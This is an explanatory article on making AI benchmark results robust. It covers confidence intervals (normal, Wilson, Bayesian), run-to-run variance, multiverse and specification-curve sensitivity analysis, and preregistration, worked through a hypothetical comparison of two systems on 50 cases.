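# Testing whether AI evaluation results hold up: alternative scoring, weighting and case order, and intervals in place of single scores

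## What a benchmark score leaves uncertain

An AI evaluation gives a system a set of tasks, grades the responses and combines the grades into a number. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed, shared set of tasks and a fixed way of grading, so that many systems can take the same test. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and companies and regulators consult them when deciding what to deploy or allow. Most of these readers want to know whether one system is better than another. That comparison may be based on only a few dozen or a few hundred tasks, a single attempt at each, and decisions about grading and averaging that somebody made early on and perhaps never wrote down.

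A's lead over B may be due to luck, in which case other questions or another attempt would have put B ahead. The lead may also depend on how the evaluators calculated the scores, and an equally reasonable method would put B ahead. A confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values around the score, accounts for luck. Sensitivity analysis addresses the choice of method by recalculating the result under other defensible choices to see whether the conclusion holds.

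### From responses to a ranking

A case is one question or task in a benchmark, and a run is one attempt by a system at a case. These terms vary between sources. For example, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, calls them "test items" and "trials" in *Best Practice* (2026), its guidance for outside evaluators.

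A scoring rule turns each response into a number. The simplest rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including a refusal to answer. Each case has a weight, the weighted average of these numbers is the aggregate score, and systems are ranked by that score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, where a response earns its point only if it matches a stored answer. Partial credit appeared in 20.9%, and 17.1% used a language model as a judge.

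Drawing a conclusion about ability from a benchmark score also requires assuming that the benchmark measures that ability. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Whether word problems are a fair measure of such reasoning is a question of what Bean and colleagues call construct validity. Intervals and recomputation don't answer that question, because they address only how responses are turned into a score.

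Published scores tend not to show those steps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the source of the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. The figure is accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as reported in one organisation's collection of results. A reader could easily take "MATH" to mean something else.

### Two systems and 50 cases

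A hypothetical evaluation, small enough to check by hand, has 50 cases, 30 short and 20 long. Two systems each attempt every case once, and either may abstain (decline to answer).

| | Short (30) | Long (20) | All (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 27 | 11 | 38 (76%) |
| A wrong | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| A abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B right | 21 | 12 | 33 (66%) |
| B wrong | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B abstains | 6 | 6 | 12 |
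| Both right | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Only A right | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Only B right | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Neither right | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The claim being tested, that A is better than B, rests on a gap of 10 percentage points over 50 cases. Each case is worth 2 points, so the gap amounts to five cases. The systems do equally well or equally badly on 37 cases, so A's lead comes entirely from the other 13, where A does better on 9 and B on 4. If five of the 100 verdicts (one per system per case) had gone the other way in B's favour, the evaluation would have ended in a tie.

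### Chance

Luck affects a benchmark score through the selection of cases and through the run itself. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as draws from an unseen "question universe" and argues that the quantity of interest is the average score across that universe. The 50 cases above might, by chance, include several that suit A. The paper also describes a system's score on a given question as the sum of its mean score (its average if the question were asked infinitely many times) and a random component, which is the deviation from that mean on a particular run.

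Benchmark scores vary more between repeated runs than the common practice of running each test once would suggest. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve configurations of software agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues. Each configuration's score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 points across its ten runs. One configuration averaged 31.4% and ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model always choose the most likely next word, did not help, and one model's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. A gain of two or three points from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

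Aggregate scores vary less from run to run than the individual verdicts they summarize. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, five runs of one agent in the same configuration gave an overall quality index with a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet of the 32 checks on whether the agent had completed its task, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 gave mixed results. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) found the same pattern on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges which of two answers to a prompt is better. Running the same judge again on the same 500 prompts and answers moved the score by about one point but changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. Similar numbers of outcomes changed in each direction, so most of the changes cancelled out.

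Small differences in score between reruns can still change a model's rank. When Yorke compared the model under test, GPT-4.1 mini, with 27 others that had published results, it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 in three unchanged reruns, because several models near it in the ranking scored within about two points of one another.

A single score, such as A's 76%, is a point estimate. A confidence interval is a range around that estimate, computed by a method meant to capture the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%, over many repetitions of the whole evaluation. The method's actual rate is called its coverage, and it can be well below the stated rate.

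The "true value" depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *New Report*, a 2026 summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of a longer technical document, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also include the uncertainty from selecting the questions, and two models can differ significantly on benchmark accuracy without differing significantly on generalized accuracy.

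*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows how much the certainty of a ranking can depend on what counts as the sample. The paper uses the results of 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. If every combination of question and wording counts as a separate observation, each model has 570,000 observations and the ranking looks clear. If the 57 subjects are the sample instead, the differences between the models' averages are the same, but the ranks overlap and any of three models could be fourth from the top. The first calculation supports a statement about this particular set of questions and wordings, while predicting how the models would do on a new subject requires the second. For the two invented systems, "better" is most naturally read in the broad sense that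 A should also beat B on new cases of the same kind.

### Choice

A score can also depend on how the responses are judged. After the unchanged reruns, Yorke altered the judge's instructions and kept the prompts and answers the same. One variant asked for a verdict without reasoning first and dropped several other instructions. GPT-4.1 mini's score against o3-mini fell from 53.45 to 49.36, a drop of 4.09 points (95% interval 2.47 to 5.68) that chance variation between reruns is unlikely to explain. A score of 50 means a draw, so GPT-4.1 mini went from somewhat ahead to roughly level, largely because the judge called a tie on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%. A judge that reasons first is arguably better, but an evaluator short of money could defend the terse version, and a reader who saw only the final score couldn't tell which version produced it.

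The invented evaluation also has choices built into it, though nobody had to make them consciously. A plain average gives the short cases 60% of the weight because they make up 30 of the 50 cases. A leads on the short cases, 90% to 70%, but B leads on the long ones, 60% to 55%. The scoring rule also gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer. B was right on 33 of the 38 cases it answered, or 87%, compared with 76% for A, so someone for whom wrong answers do real damage might well prefer B. Case order doesn't affect an average, but it can affect a ranking that updates each system's rating after every head-to-head result.

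A specification is one complete set of such decisions, covering scoring, weights, case order and which cases to exclude. The 10-point lead is the result under one specification.

### Why neither check replaces the other

An interval shows how much a score might vary with other cases or runs under the same scoring rule and weights. Collecting more cases narrows the interval. If the scoring rule or weights are the real problem, this makes matters worse, because the score looks more reliable than it is.

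Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that when a score depends on the wording of a prompt or the choice of judge, an interval that allows only for the sampling of cases becomes less reliable as cases are added. In a simplified version of the argument, the variance of a score is σ²(cases)/N + σ²(wordings)/V, where N is the number of cases and V the number of prompt wordings. With a single wording, adding cases shrinks only the first term. Suppose a system's true score is about 50%, so that the sampling of cases typically shifts the result by 5 points with 100 cases and by 0.5 points with 10,000, and that the wording typically shifts it by 2 points either way. If both errors follow a bell curve, a nominal 95% interval that allows only for the cases contains the average over all wordings about 93% of the time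 with 100 cases, but only about 37% of the time with 10,000. Messing finds the same decline in simulations and in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of model answers.

A wider interval can also cover some of the evaluator's choices. Messing does this for prompt wordings, treating them as random draws from a pool of equivalent phrasings. This is sensible when such a pool exists and nobody cares which phrasing was used. Treating a scoring rule this way is much harder to defend, because how bad a wrong answer is depends on who will use the system and for what, and there is no population of penalties from which the evaluator drew one. Messing therefore recommends reporting the effect of fixed choices, such as the scoring method, as sensitivity next to the estimate, unless the evaluator averages over them.

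Sensitivity analysis has the opposite limitation. If A came out ahead of B under all of a hundred specifications, that would be evidence that the choice of specification does not matter much. But all hundred calculations would use the same 50 cases, and if those cases happened to favor A, they would do so in most of the calculations.

The checks also depend on each other in a more practical way. Changing a weight only requires recalculating scores from existing responses, but changing a judge or a prompt requires a new run, and results vary by chance between runs. Yorke found that telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, while unchanged reruns changed about 20%. The new instructions therefore accounted for 6.7 points. Without the unchanged reruns, most of the 26.9% would have been wrongly attributed to the instructions.

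### How often papers report any of this

Arawjo (2026) writes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that only 16% of over 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. The figure comes from a review by Bean and colleagues, whose claim is a little narrower. They found that 16.0% of the 445 papers, or about 71, "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results".

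The 16% figure calls for some caution. The review covers papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and stops at 2024, so it may miss benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it cannot show whether practice has improved since. Most papers had one main reviewer. On the 46 that two people reviewed independently, agreement across the categorical questions was only moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give). Even so, the true share seems unlikely to be a majority. In a more recent and much smaller count, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that 21 of 28 results reported in studies of AI in hiring were point estimates with no measure of variability.

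Official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now asks for results to be reported with standard errors or intervals, which would help show how much a score could vary by chance. The effects of evaluators' choices, such as prompts and temperature, are reported even less often. In a survey of ten benchmarks, Messing found none that broke down how much of the variation came from prompts or temperature.

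Outsiders can seldom resolve this uncertainty themselves. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 public results and found that 96.5% of the entries, each a combination of model, benchmark and metric, lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Temperature was missing from 93.9% of entries. Where more than one organisation had reported the same metric, results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in just over half of the 181 groups. The comparison does not account for sampling variation, so some of those disagreements may be due to chance and some to different set-ups. It is hard to tell which when the settings are missing.

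## Stating the claim and choosing which alternatives to test

"A is better than B" is too vague to test. It could mean that A gets more questions right or that A is safer to rely on, and evidence against one meaning doesn't count against the other. A testable claim specifies the systems, the kind of case, the quantity compared and what result would count against it. For the invented evaluation, one such claim is that A answers a larger share of new cases correctly than B, when the cases are of the same kind and have the same 60:40 mix of short and long. This claim fails if chance could easily have produced A's lead, or if B comes out ahead when someone measures the same share in another sound way.

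*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) also recommends writing down the exact model version and the decision rule in advance. The version matters because a provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. The decision rule can include a minimum difference. Someone who would switch from B to A only for a gain of at least 5 points needs stronger evidence than someone who just wants to know which scores higher.

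### Different claims need different checks

"A scores higher than B" is a claim about a difference, so a change that moves both scores by the same amount doesn't affect it. If a stricter way of reading the responses removed three correct answers from each system, A would fall from 76% to 70% and B from 66% to 60%, but A would still lead by 10 points. The evaluator needs an interval for the difference and should check whether the leader changes under other evaluation choices.

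The same strict reading could overturn a claim about a threshold. If the requirement is 75%, A passes at 76% and fails at 70%. To show that a score is below the threshold, the whole interval must lie below it. An interval that includes the threshold supports neither "below" nor "above". A threshold is also tied to a particular scoring rule, so a 75% requirement set for plain accuracy means little once wrong answers lose points.

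The claim "A is among the top three" depends on systems it doesn't mention. A can drop to fourth when a rival gains a point, even if A's own score stays the same, so the check has to recalculate the scores of every system near the cut-off. The claim can also hold when A's exact rank is uncertain, since a system that moves between first and second is always in the top three.

### Listing the alternatives

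Psychologists and economists developed most of the method for checking whether a claim holds up under other analysis choices. In a multiverse analysis, researchers repeat an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, trace the name to a 2016 paper that Gelman co-wrote. The 2016 paper criticised a study that linked women's fertility and relationship status to outcomes such as political attitudes. It showed the results the study could have produced with 120 to 210 other specifications.

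A specification curve shows such results in one graph, with the estimates in order of size and the choices behind each one marked underneath. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, applied it to a disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. They identified five decisions, such as which storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name, and combined the options into 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most were in the same direction as the original finding, but only 37 were statistically significant.

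Simonsohn and colleagues build the list of specifications in three steps. The researcher writes down every decision between the hypothesis and the result, then the reasonable options for each decision, and then all the combinations of those options. The researcher keeps a combination only if it is consistent with the theory under test, statistically valid and not redundant. For example, a researcher might replace a variable x with log(x+1) or log(x+1.1), but including both would be redundant.

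The decisions in an AI evaluation include which cases to use, how to word the prompts, how many attempts to allow, and how to grade and average the results. Some are easy to overlook, such as how to handle refusals. Vaccaro points out that researchers can exclude a refusal, retry it, fill in a value or count it as a separate category, and that this choice can substantially change the results.

*Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), defines an option as defensible if it could survive peer review as the only analysis in a paper. It recommends applying the same test to combinations of options, because two sound options may not work together. For instance, an evaluator can leave abstentions out of the total or give them partial credit, but not both.

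Common practice can help show which choices are defensible, but it can also preserve bad habits. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) instead looked for evidence by comparing eight aspects of evaluation set-ups on language models saved at successive stages of training. They preferred set-ups whose scores changed steadily, were not random and ranked models consistently. Using several prompts was consistently useful, while the best way to formulate the task depended on the size of the model. An evaluator should not prefer whichever set-up produces the biggest gap between A and B. Short and colleagues warn against selecting analyses by the size of the effect, since bias in the measurement can also make an effect larger.

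### What a disagreement means

Suppose an alternative on the list puts B ahead. What follows depends on what the alternative changed.

Some alternatives measure the same quantity in another way. For example, a parser is a program that extracts the final answer from a response. One parser might take the last number, and another the number after the word "answer". If they extract different answers from the same response, at least one extraction is wrong. The evaluator can deal with this measurement error by reading the disputed responses and repairing or discarding the worse parser.

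Keeping a poor measure for completeness does harm. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, criticise a study of teenagers' well-being that included more than 15,000 shortened versions of its questionnaires. One full 25-item questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.80, meaning about 80% of the variation in its scores was signal rather than noise. They estimate that a single item has a reliability of about 0.14.

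Other alternatives measure a different quantity. Taking points off for wrong answers measures how useful a system is when errors are harmful, rather than how often it is right. A could score higher on one measure and B on the other with both calculations correct, so the choice between them depends on what the user values. Short and colleagues give a similar example from psychology, where researchers score the same task either by the proportion of correct responses or by d′, which corrects for a bias towards one response. Both measures are common and defensible.

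Finally, some alternatives are arbitrary, such as the order of the cases or the random seed, a number that fixes a system's random choices. Nobody has a reason to prefer seed 7 to seed 8, so a claim about the systems should not depend on the seed. If it does, the evaluator can average over many seeds and should include the variation between them in the interval. If the claim depends on the order of the cases, a method that ignores order is usually better.

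The same choice can belong to different kinds depending on what changes. Two phrasings of a question are normally arbitrary alternatives, but a phrasing that allows the system to abstain changes the task. Similarly, one of Yorke's variants instructed the judge to put accuracy first, which changed what the judge was measuring.

For the claim that A answers a larger share of cases correctly, the choices in the invented evaluation fall out like this:

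| Original choice | Alternative | Kind | If the winner changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parser reads the answers | A second parser | Same quantity | Find the grading errors |
| Wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0 | Wrong answers lose points | Different quantity | Ask how costly errors are |
| All 50 cases count | Only answered cases count | Different quantity | Ask whether abstaining is acceptable |
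| Short cases have 60% of the weight | Short and long cases have 50% each | Different quantity | Ask which mix users will have |
| One run with one seed | Other seeds | Arbitrary | Run more and average |
| Cases in their listed order | Shuffled cases | Arbitrary | Use a method that ignores order |

The weights are the hardest to classify. If the evaluator chose 30 short and 20 long cases because users send that mix, giving each group half the weight changes which users the claim is about. But if the evaluator wrote more short cases because they were easier to write, nobody has decided which mix the claim is about, and the evaluator should decide now.

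### Why mixing them misleads

Del Giudice and Gangestad object that many multiverse analyses treat unequal alternatives as interchangeable. Five decisions with two options each give 32 specifications. If one option is clearly better for each decision, only one specification, or about 3%, gets all five right, and the other 31 can obscure its result.

They demonstrated this with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation had a true standardised direct effect of 0.20 on depression. They first analysed the data in 1,216 ways without asking which were sensible. The median estimate was 0.01, which looks like no effect. Many of these analyses used weak measures of inflammation or adjusted for fatigue. In the simulation, both inflammation and depression caused fatigue, so adjusting for it distorted the relationship between them. Only six specifications used well-justified options throughout,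 and all six gave a significant effect of between 0.14 and 0.16.

A researcher with real data would not know what causes fatigue. Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore ran six more specifications under a plausible but false account of its role, and these gave estimates close to zero. The data could not show which account was correct, but sorting the alternatives had still reduced 1,216 results to one disagreement that further research could address. They recommend separate, openly exploratory analyses for such uncertain choices.

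The simulation can't show how often this happens in practice, because its designers deliberately made the large set indiscriminate. Rohrer and colleagues cite a real example from political science, in which a set of analyses appeared to show that results varied widely with the choice of model. When a critic, Auspurg, settled on one clear quantity to estimate, many of the models were no longer justified, and these had produced much of the variation.

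Simonsohn and colleagues would also exclude invalid specifications, so the two sides agree on the principle. The invented evaluation should therefore keep accuracy and penalised scores apart. "A wins under 70% of specifications" means little if the list mixes them, because the percentage depends on how many penalties the evaluator happened to include. It is better to vary the parser and the seed within each scoring rule and report a separate result for each rule.

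Researchers can sort alternatives carefully and still disagree. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that applied specification curves to the same three data sets on teenagers and digital technology. One concluded that any association with well-being was small. The other disputed some of the analytic decisions and found a substantial negative association for girls' use of social media. Rohrer and colleagues also worry that researchers may call alternatives equivalent when doing so helps their result. Del Giudice and Gangestad respond that researchers must justify each classification in detail. A detailed justification makes a bad classification easier to criticise, but people can usually find reasons for a choice they already like.

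### Fixing the list in advance

Evaluators should list the alternatives they will test, with their reasons for choosing them, before seeing how those alternatives affect the result. Otherwise they can make a fragile claim look robust by leaving out the alternatives that contradict it.

Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, under 2,430 specifications. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that showed the human-like effect and presented them as a successful robustness check. Vaccaro considers standard benchmarks less vulnerable to this kind of selection because their fixed questions and metrics leave fewer choices open. The risk is greater when evaluators write their own prompts and grading rules, especially as another run may cost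 only pennies.

Adding alternatives can be just as misleading. An evaluator might test ten penalties for a wrong answer, from 0.01 to 0.10 of a point. Even the largest would only cut A's lead over the 50 cases from 5 points to 4.3. The evaluator could truthfully report that A won under all ten scoring rules, but testing a single small penalty would have been almost as informative. Short and colleagues warn that overlapping analyses like these create a false impression of robustness. Before adding an alternative, an evaluator can ask whether it could plausibly change the conclusion and whether another item on the list already covers it.

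Preregistration means publicly committing to a plan before collecting the data. Committing to a single specification prevents an evaluator from trying several and reporting the one with the preferred result, but it doesn't show whether another reasonable specification would have given a different result. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore suggest preregistering the whole set of reasonable specifications. Short and colleagues would include the rejected combinations and the reasons for rejecting them, and Vaccaro asks for the history of pilot tests as well. Someone who tried fifteen prompts before registering one has done nothing improper, but may have chosen the prompt that gave the expected answer.

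*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter test for researchers who use language models to analyse data. They register their configuration, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, which they could not have used to tune it. This doesn't suit a claim about two particular systems, because a new model would be a different system. The evaluator could instead hold back some cases and use them only after fixing the list of alternatives.

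Evaluators sometimes think of good alternatives only after seeing the result. They can still run them, but should label them as additions. Anyone checking a published evaluation already knows the result before choosing any alternatives. They can partly guard against picking only the options that overturn it by taking options from the same evaluators' earlier work, as the 2016 multiverse paper did.

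## Putting an interval on one system's score

System A answered 38 of the 50 invented cases correctly. A different 50 cases of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different score, and an evaluator can use the original score to estimate the likely size of the difference.

### The standard error and the normal interval

Suppose A's true success rate on cases of this kind is p. On a single case, A scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average score is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², and this simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent cases add up, so the number of right answers in n cases has a variance of np(1 − p). Turning that number into a share means dividing it by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error,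 the typical distance between an observed score and the true rate:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Because p is unknown, evaluators usually use the observed score, p̂, instead. For A, the standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50) = 0.060, or 6 percentage points.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, or normal distribution, even if each result is only a zero or a one. About 95% of that distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the usual 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × SE. For A, this is 76% ± 12 points, or 64% to 88%.

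*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for language models and suggests printing the standard error under every score, along with the number of questions. When each case is run once and scored right or wrong, p(1 − p) already includes the variation between runs, so A's interval accounts for chance in both the run and the choice of cases.

The formula works only for right-or-wrong scores. With partial credit, the evaluator has to estimate the variance from the scores themselves, as Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1), where sᵢ is the score on case i and s̄ is the average. Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the right-or-wrong formula for fractional scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

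The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so cutting A's margin from 12 points to 3 would take sixteen times as many cases, or 800.

### Perfect and near-perfect scores

Suppose a system gets 30 out of 30. Then p̂ is 1, the standard error is √(1 × 0 / 30) = 0, and the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%, which implies that the system never fails. That interval is too narrow, because a system that is right 95% of the time gets 30 out of 30 in about one test in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). The normal interval is also wrong for near-perfect scores. At 29 out of 30, it runs from 90% to 103%, above the highest possible score.

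*Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows the normal interval failing in two ways on real results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. For three of the six models, including GPT-4, the interval either extended beyond the possible range of scores or had zero width.

The cause is the step that replaced p with p̂. A score near 100% makes the standard error look tiny, whereas the true rate may be lower and its standard error much larger. The Wilson interval avoids that step. It takes each possible true rate p with the standard error that p itself implies, and keeps every p for which the observed score is at most 1.96 standard errors away. In symbols, it keeps every p that satisfies |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96. Solving this for p gives the two ends of the interval:

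( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For A, the formula gives 0.741 ± 0.116, or 63% to 86%. The midpoint is slightly below A's score of 76% because the formula in effect adds about four cases, half of them right. When every answer is right, the upper end is 100% and the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²). For 30 cases, the lower end is 30/33.84, or 89%.

A Bayesian interval is calculated differently but gives nearly the same result. It starts from a prior, the distribution of what the evaluator considers plausible before seeing any data. If every true rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible and the system then gets S of N cases right, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and the interval is its middle 95%. For A that distribution is Beta(39, 13). Statisticians call this a credible interval because it has a different meaning: given the prior, the true rate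 has a 95% probability of being inside it.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian (Beta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 of 50 | 64% to 88% | 63% to 86% | 63% to 86% |
| 29 of 30 | 90% to 103% | 83% to 99% | 83% to 99% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% | 89% to 100% |

Both alternatives take one line of code. In Python's SciPy library, `binomtest(38, 50).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` returns the Wilson interval, and `beta(39, 13).interval(0.95)` returns the Bayesian one.

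### How often the intervals contain the true rate

You can work out coverage by hand for a small test. Suppose a system with a true rate of 95% is tested on 30 cases. It gets every case right with probability 0.21, and the normal interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%, missing the true rate. Across all possible scores, the normal interval covers the true rate 78% of the time, when it should do so 95% of the time. The Wilson interval covers it 94% of the time.

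Bowyer and colleagues checked this more broadly with simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each contained the true accuracy. In small benchmarks, both normal and bootstrap intervals contained it much less often than their confidence levels implied. A bootstrap repeatedly draws cases with replacement from the observed results, recalculates the score each time and uses the spread of those scores to set the interval. If all 30 observed answers are right, every redrawn set also scores 100%, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, just as the normal interval does.

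The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true accuracy at close to their stated rates, even in the smallest benchmarks. The test favored the Bayesian interval over the Wilson interval, because the simulated accuracies came from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian prior assumes, which guarantees that its coverage is correct on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method whose coverage never falls below the stated rate, and found it wider than necessary.

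Arawjo tested eleven interval methods for right-or-wrong scores on 15 to 100 cases, using twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98% and 2,000 simulated tests for each combination. Arawjo also ran a check on real results, drawing small samples from large benchmarks and treating the score on the full benchmark as the truth. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

| Cases | Normal, simulated | Bootstrap, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Normal, real | Bootstrap, real | Wilson, real |
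|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 95.3% | 96.2% |

In some settings the normal interval did far worse than its average. In the worst one it contained the true rate only 17% of the time, while the Wilson interval's coverage never fell below 91%. Pass rates near 0% or 100% are the likely reason. A system with a true rate of 98% gets 15 out of 15 about three times in four, and the normal interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%, which misses the true rate.

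Seven of the twelve simulated pass rates were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher, so the simulated columns are a harsher test of the intervals than many real benchmarks. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 cases. For right-or-wrong scores, that advice looks a little strict, since the bootstrap did well on the real data at 80 and 100 cases. But the Wilson interval is easier to compute and was reliable throughout. Miller also sees no need to bootstrap a simple average.

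For partial-credit scores between 0 and 1, Arawjo recommends calculating a t-interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back, which keeps the interval within that range. (A t-interval is a normal interval with a slightly larger multiplier for small samples.) In the simulations, this interval contained the true value 95.1% of the time, against 90.7% for the ordinary bootstrap.

Miller's advice to use the central limit theorem is compatible with Bowyer and colleagues' advice against it, because the first concerns large benchmarks and the second small ones. Miller's examples include MATH, with 5,000 questions, and a multilingual test with 2,500. If A had scored 76% on 500 cases, the normal and Wilson intervals would differ by only about 0.2 points at each end. The Wilson interval works at both sizes and takes no extra work, so an evaluator with right-or-wrong scores may as well use it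 every time.

### Ten runs of 30 cases

Evaluators often run each case several times. Ten runs of each of 30 cases give 300 verdicts, but putting n = 300 into the formula would be a mistake because the ten runs of a case all use the same question. If that question happens to suit the system, the scores on all ten runs will be higher, and they will show little about how the system would do on other questions.

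Miller's formula for the variance shows the size of the mistake. With K runs per case, the variance of the overall score is

( V(cases) + V(runs)/K ) / n

V(cases) is the variance in success rate across cases, and V(runs) is the average variance between runs of the same case. More runs per case reduce only the contribution from V(runs). In Miller's example, the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V(cases) is 1/12 and V(runs) is 1/6. For 30 cases, a normal 95% interval then has the following margins.

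| Data and calculation | Margin |
|---|---|
| One run of 30 cases | ±17.9 points |
| Ten runs of 30 cases, averaged within each case | ±11.3 points |
| Unlimited runs of 30 cases | ±10.3 points |
| Ten runs of 30 cases, treated as 300 cases | ±5.7 points |

The last margin is half of what it should be, so its interval would contain the system's true rate on new cases about 67% of the time.

The remedy is to average the runs within each case and then compute the standard error from the 30 averages. These averages are fractions, so the Wilson formula no longer applies. The natural substitute is the log-odds interval that Arawjo recommends for partial credit. There is less evidence for using it on averaged runs, because Arawjo's paper reports tests on single runs only.

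The more consistent the system is, the less the extra runs help. Arawjo collected benchmark data with five runs per question, and the median intraclass correlation (the share of the variance that lies between questions) was about 0.75. At that value, going from one run per question to ten narrows the interval by only about 12%. Using the additional runs on new questions instead would narrow it by 68%.

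Some evaluators lower the temperature to make the runs agree. Miller advises against this unless the low temperature is itself the object of study. Suppose the questions are true-or-false and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is still 1/4, and the evaluator can no longer reduce it with more runs. The expected score can also shift, for example from 67% to 75% if the chances are spread evenly between one third and 1.

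### When the benchmark is the whole population

An evaluator might object that these intervals are irrelevant because the system attempted every question in the benchmark, so there was no sampling and its score on the benchmark is exact.

Miller replies that people rarely care about the particular questions, only about the skill that the wider universe of questions would reveal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, a score of 86%. People report that score because they expect it to hold for more questions of the same kind. On that reading, it has a Wilson interval of 83% to 89%.

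The objection has some force, and NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy accommodates it. Suppose a company only ever processes the same 30 types of form and has a test case for each. It doesn't need an interval that allows for other forms, but it still needs one because the system may do better or worse the next time it sees the same 30 cases. In Miller's example, only the V(runs) part of the variance would remain, and ten runs of 30 cases would give a margin of ±4.6 points. Pooling the runs as 300 cases gives ±5.7, which is too wide for the fixed cases and far too narrow for new ones.

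NIST found a similar mismatch in real results. Intervals based on the ordinary standard error (the standard deviation of the results divided by √n) were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. A narrower interval for benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed, requires an estimate of the variation between runs, which means running at least some of the questions twice or more.

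A more awkward objection is that benchmark questions aren't drawn at random. People write them and often discard those that seem too easy or too ambiguous. The larger population is, at best, all the questions the same people would have written and kept, and the interval describes performance on those. For a company whose customers ask other kinds of questions, the interval is a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, because the amount added by that difference can't be calculated from the benchmark.

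### Cases that come in groups

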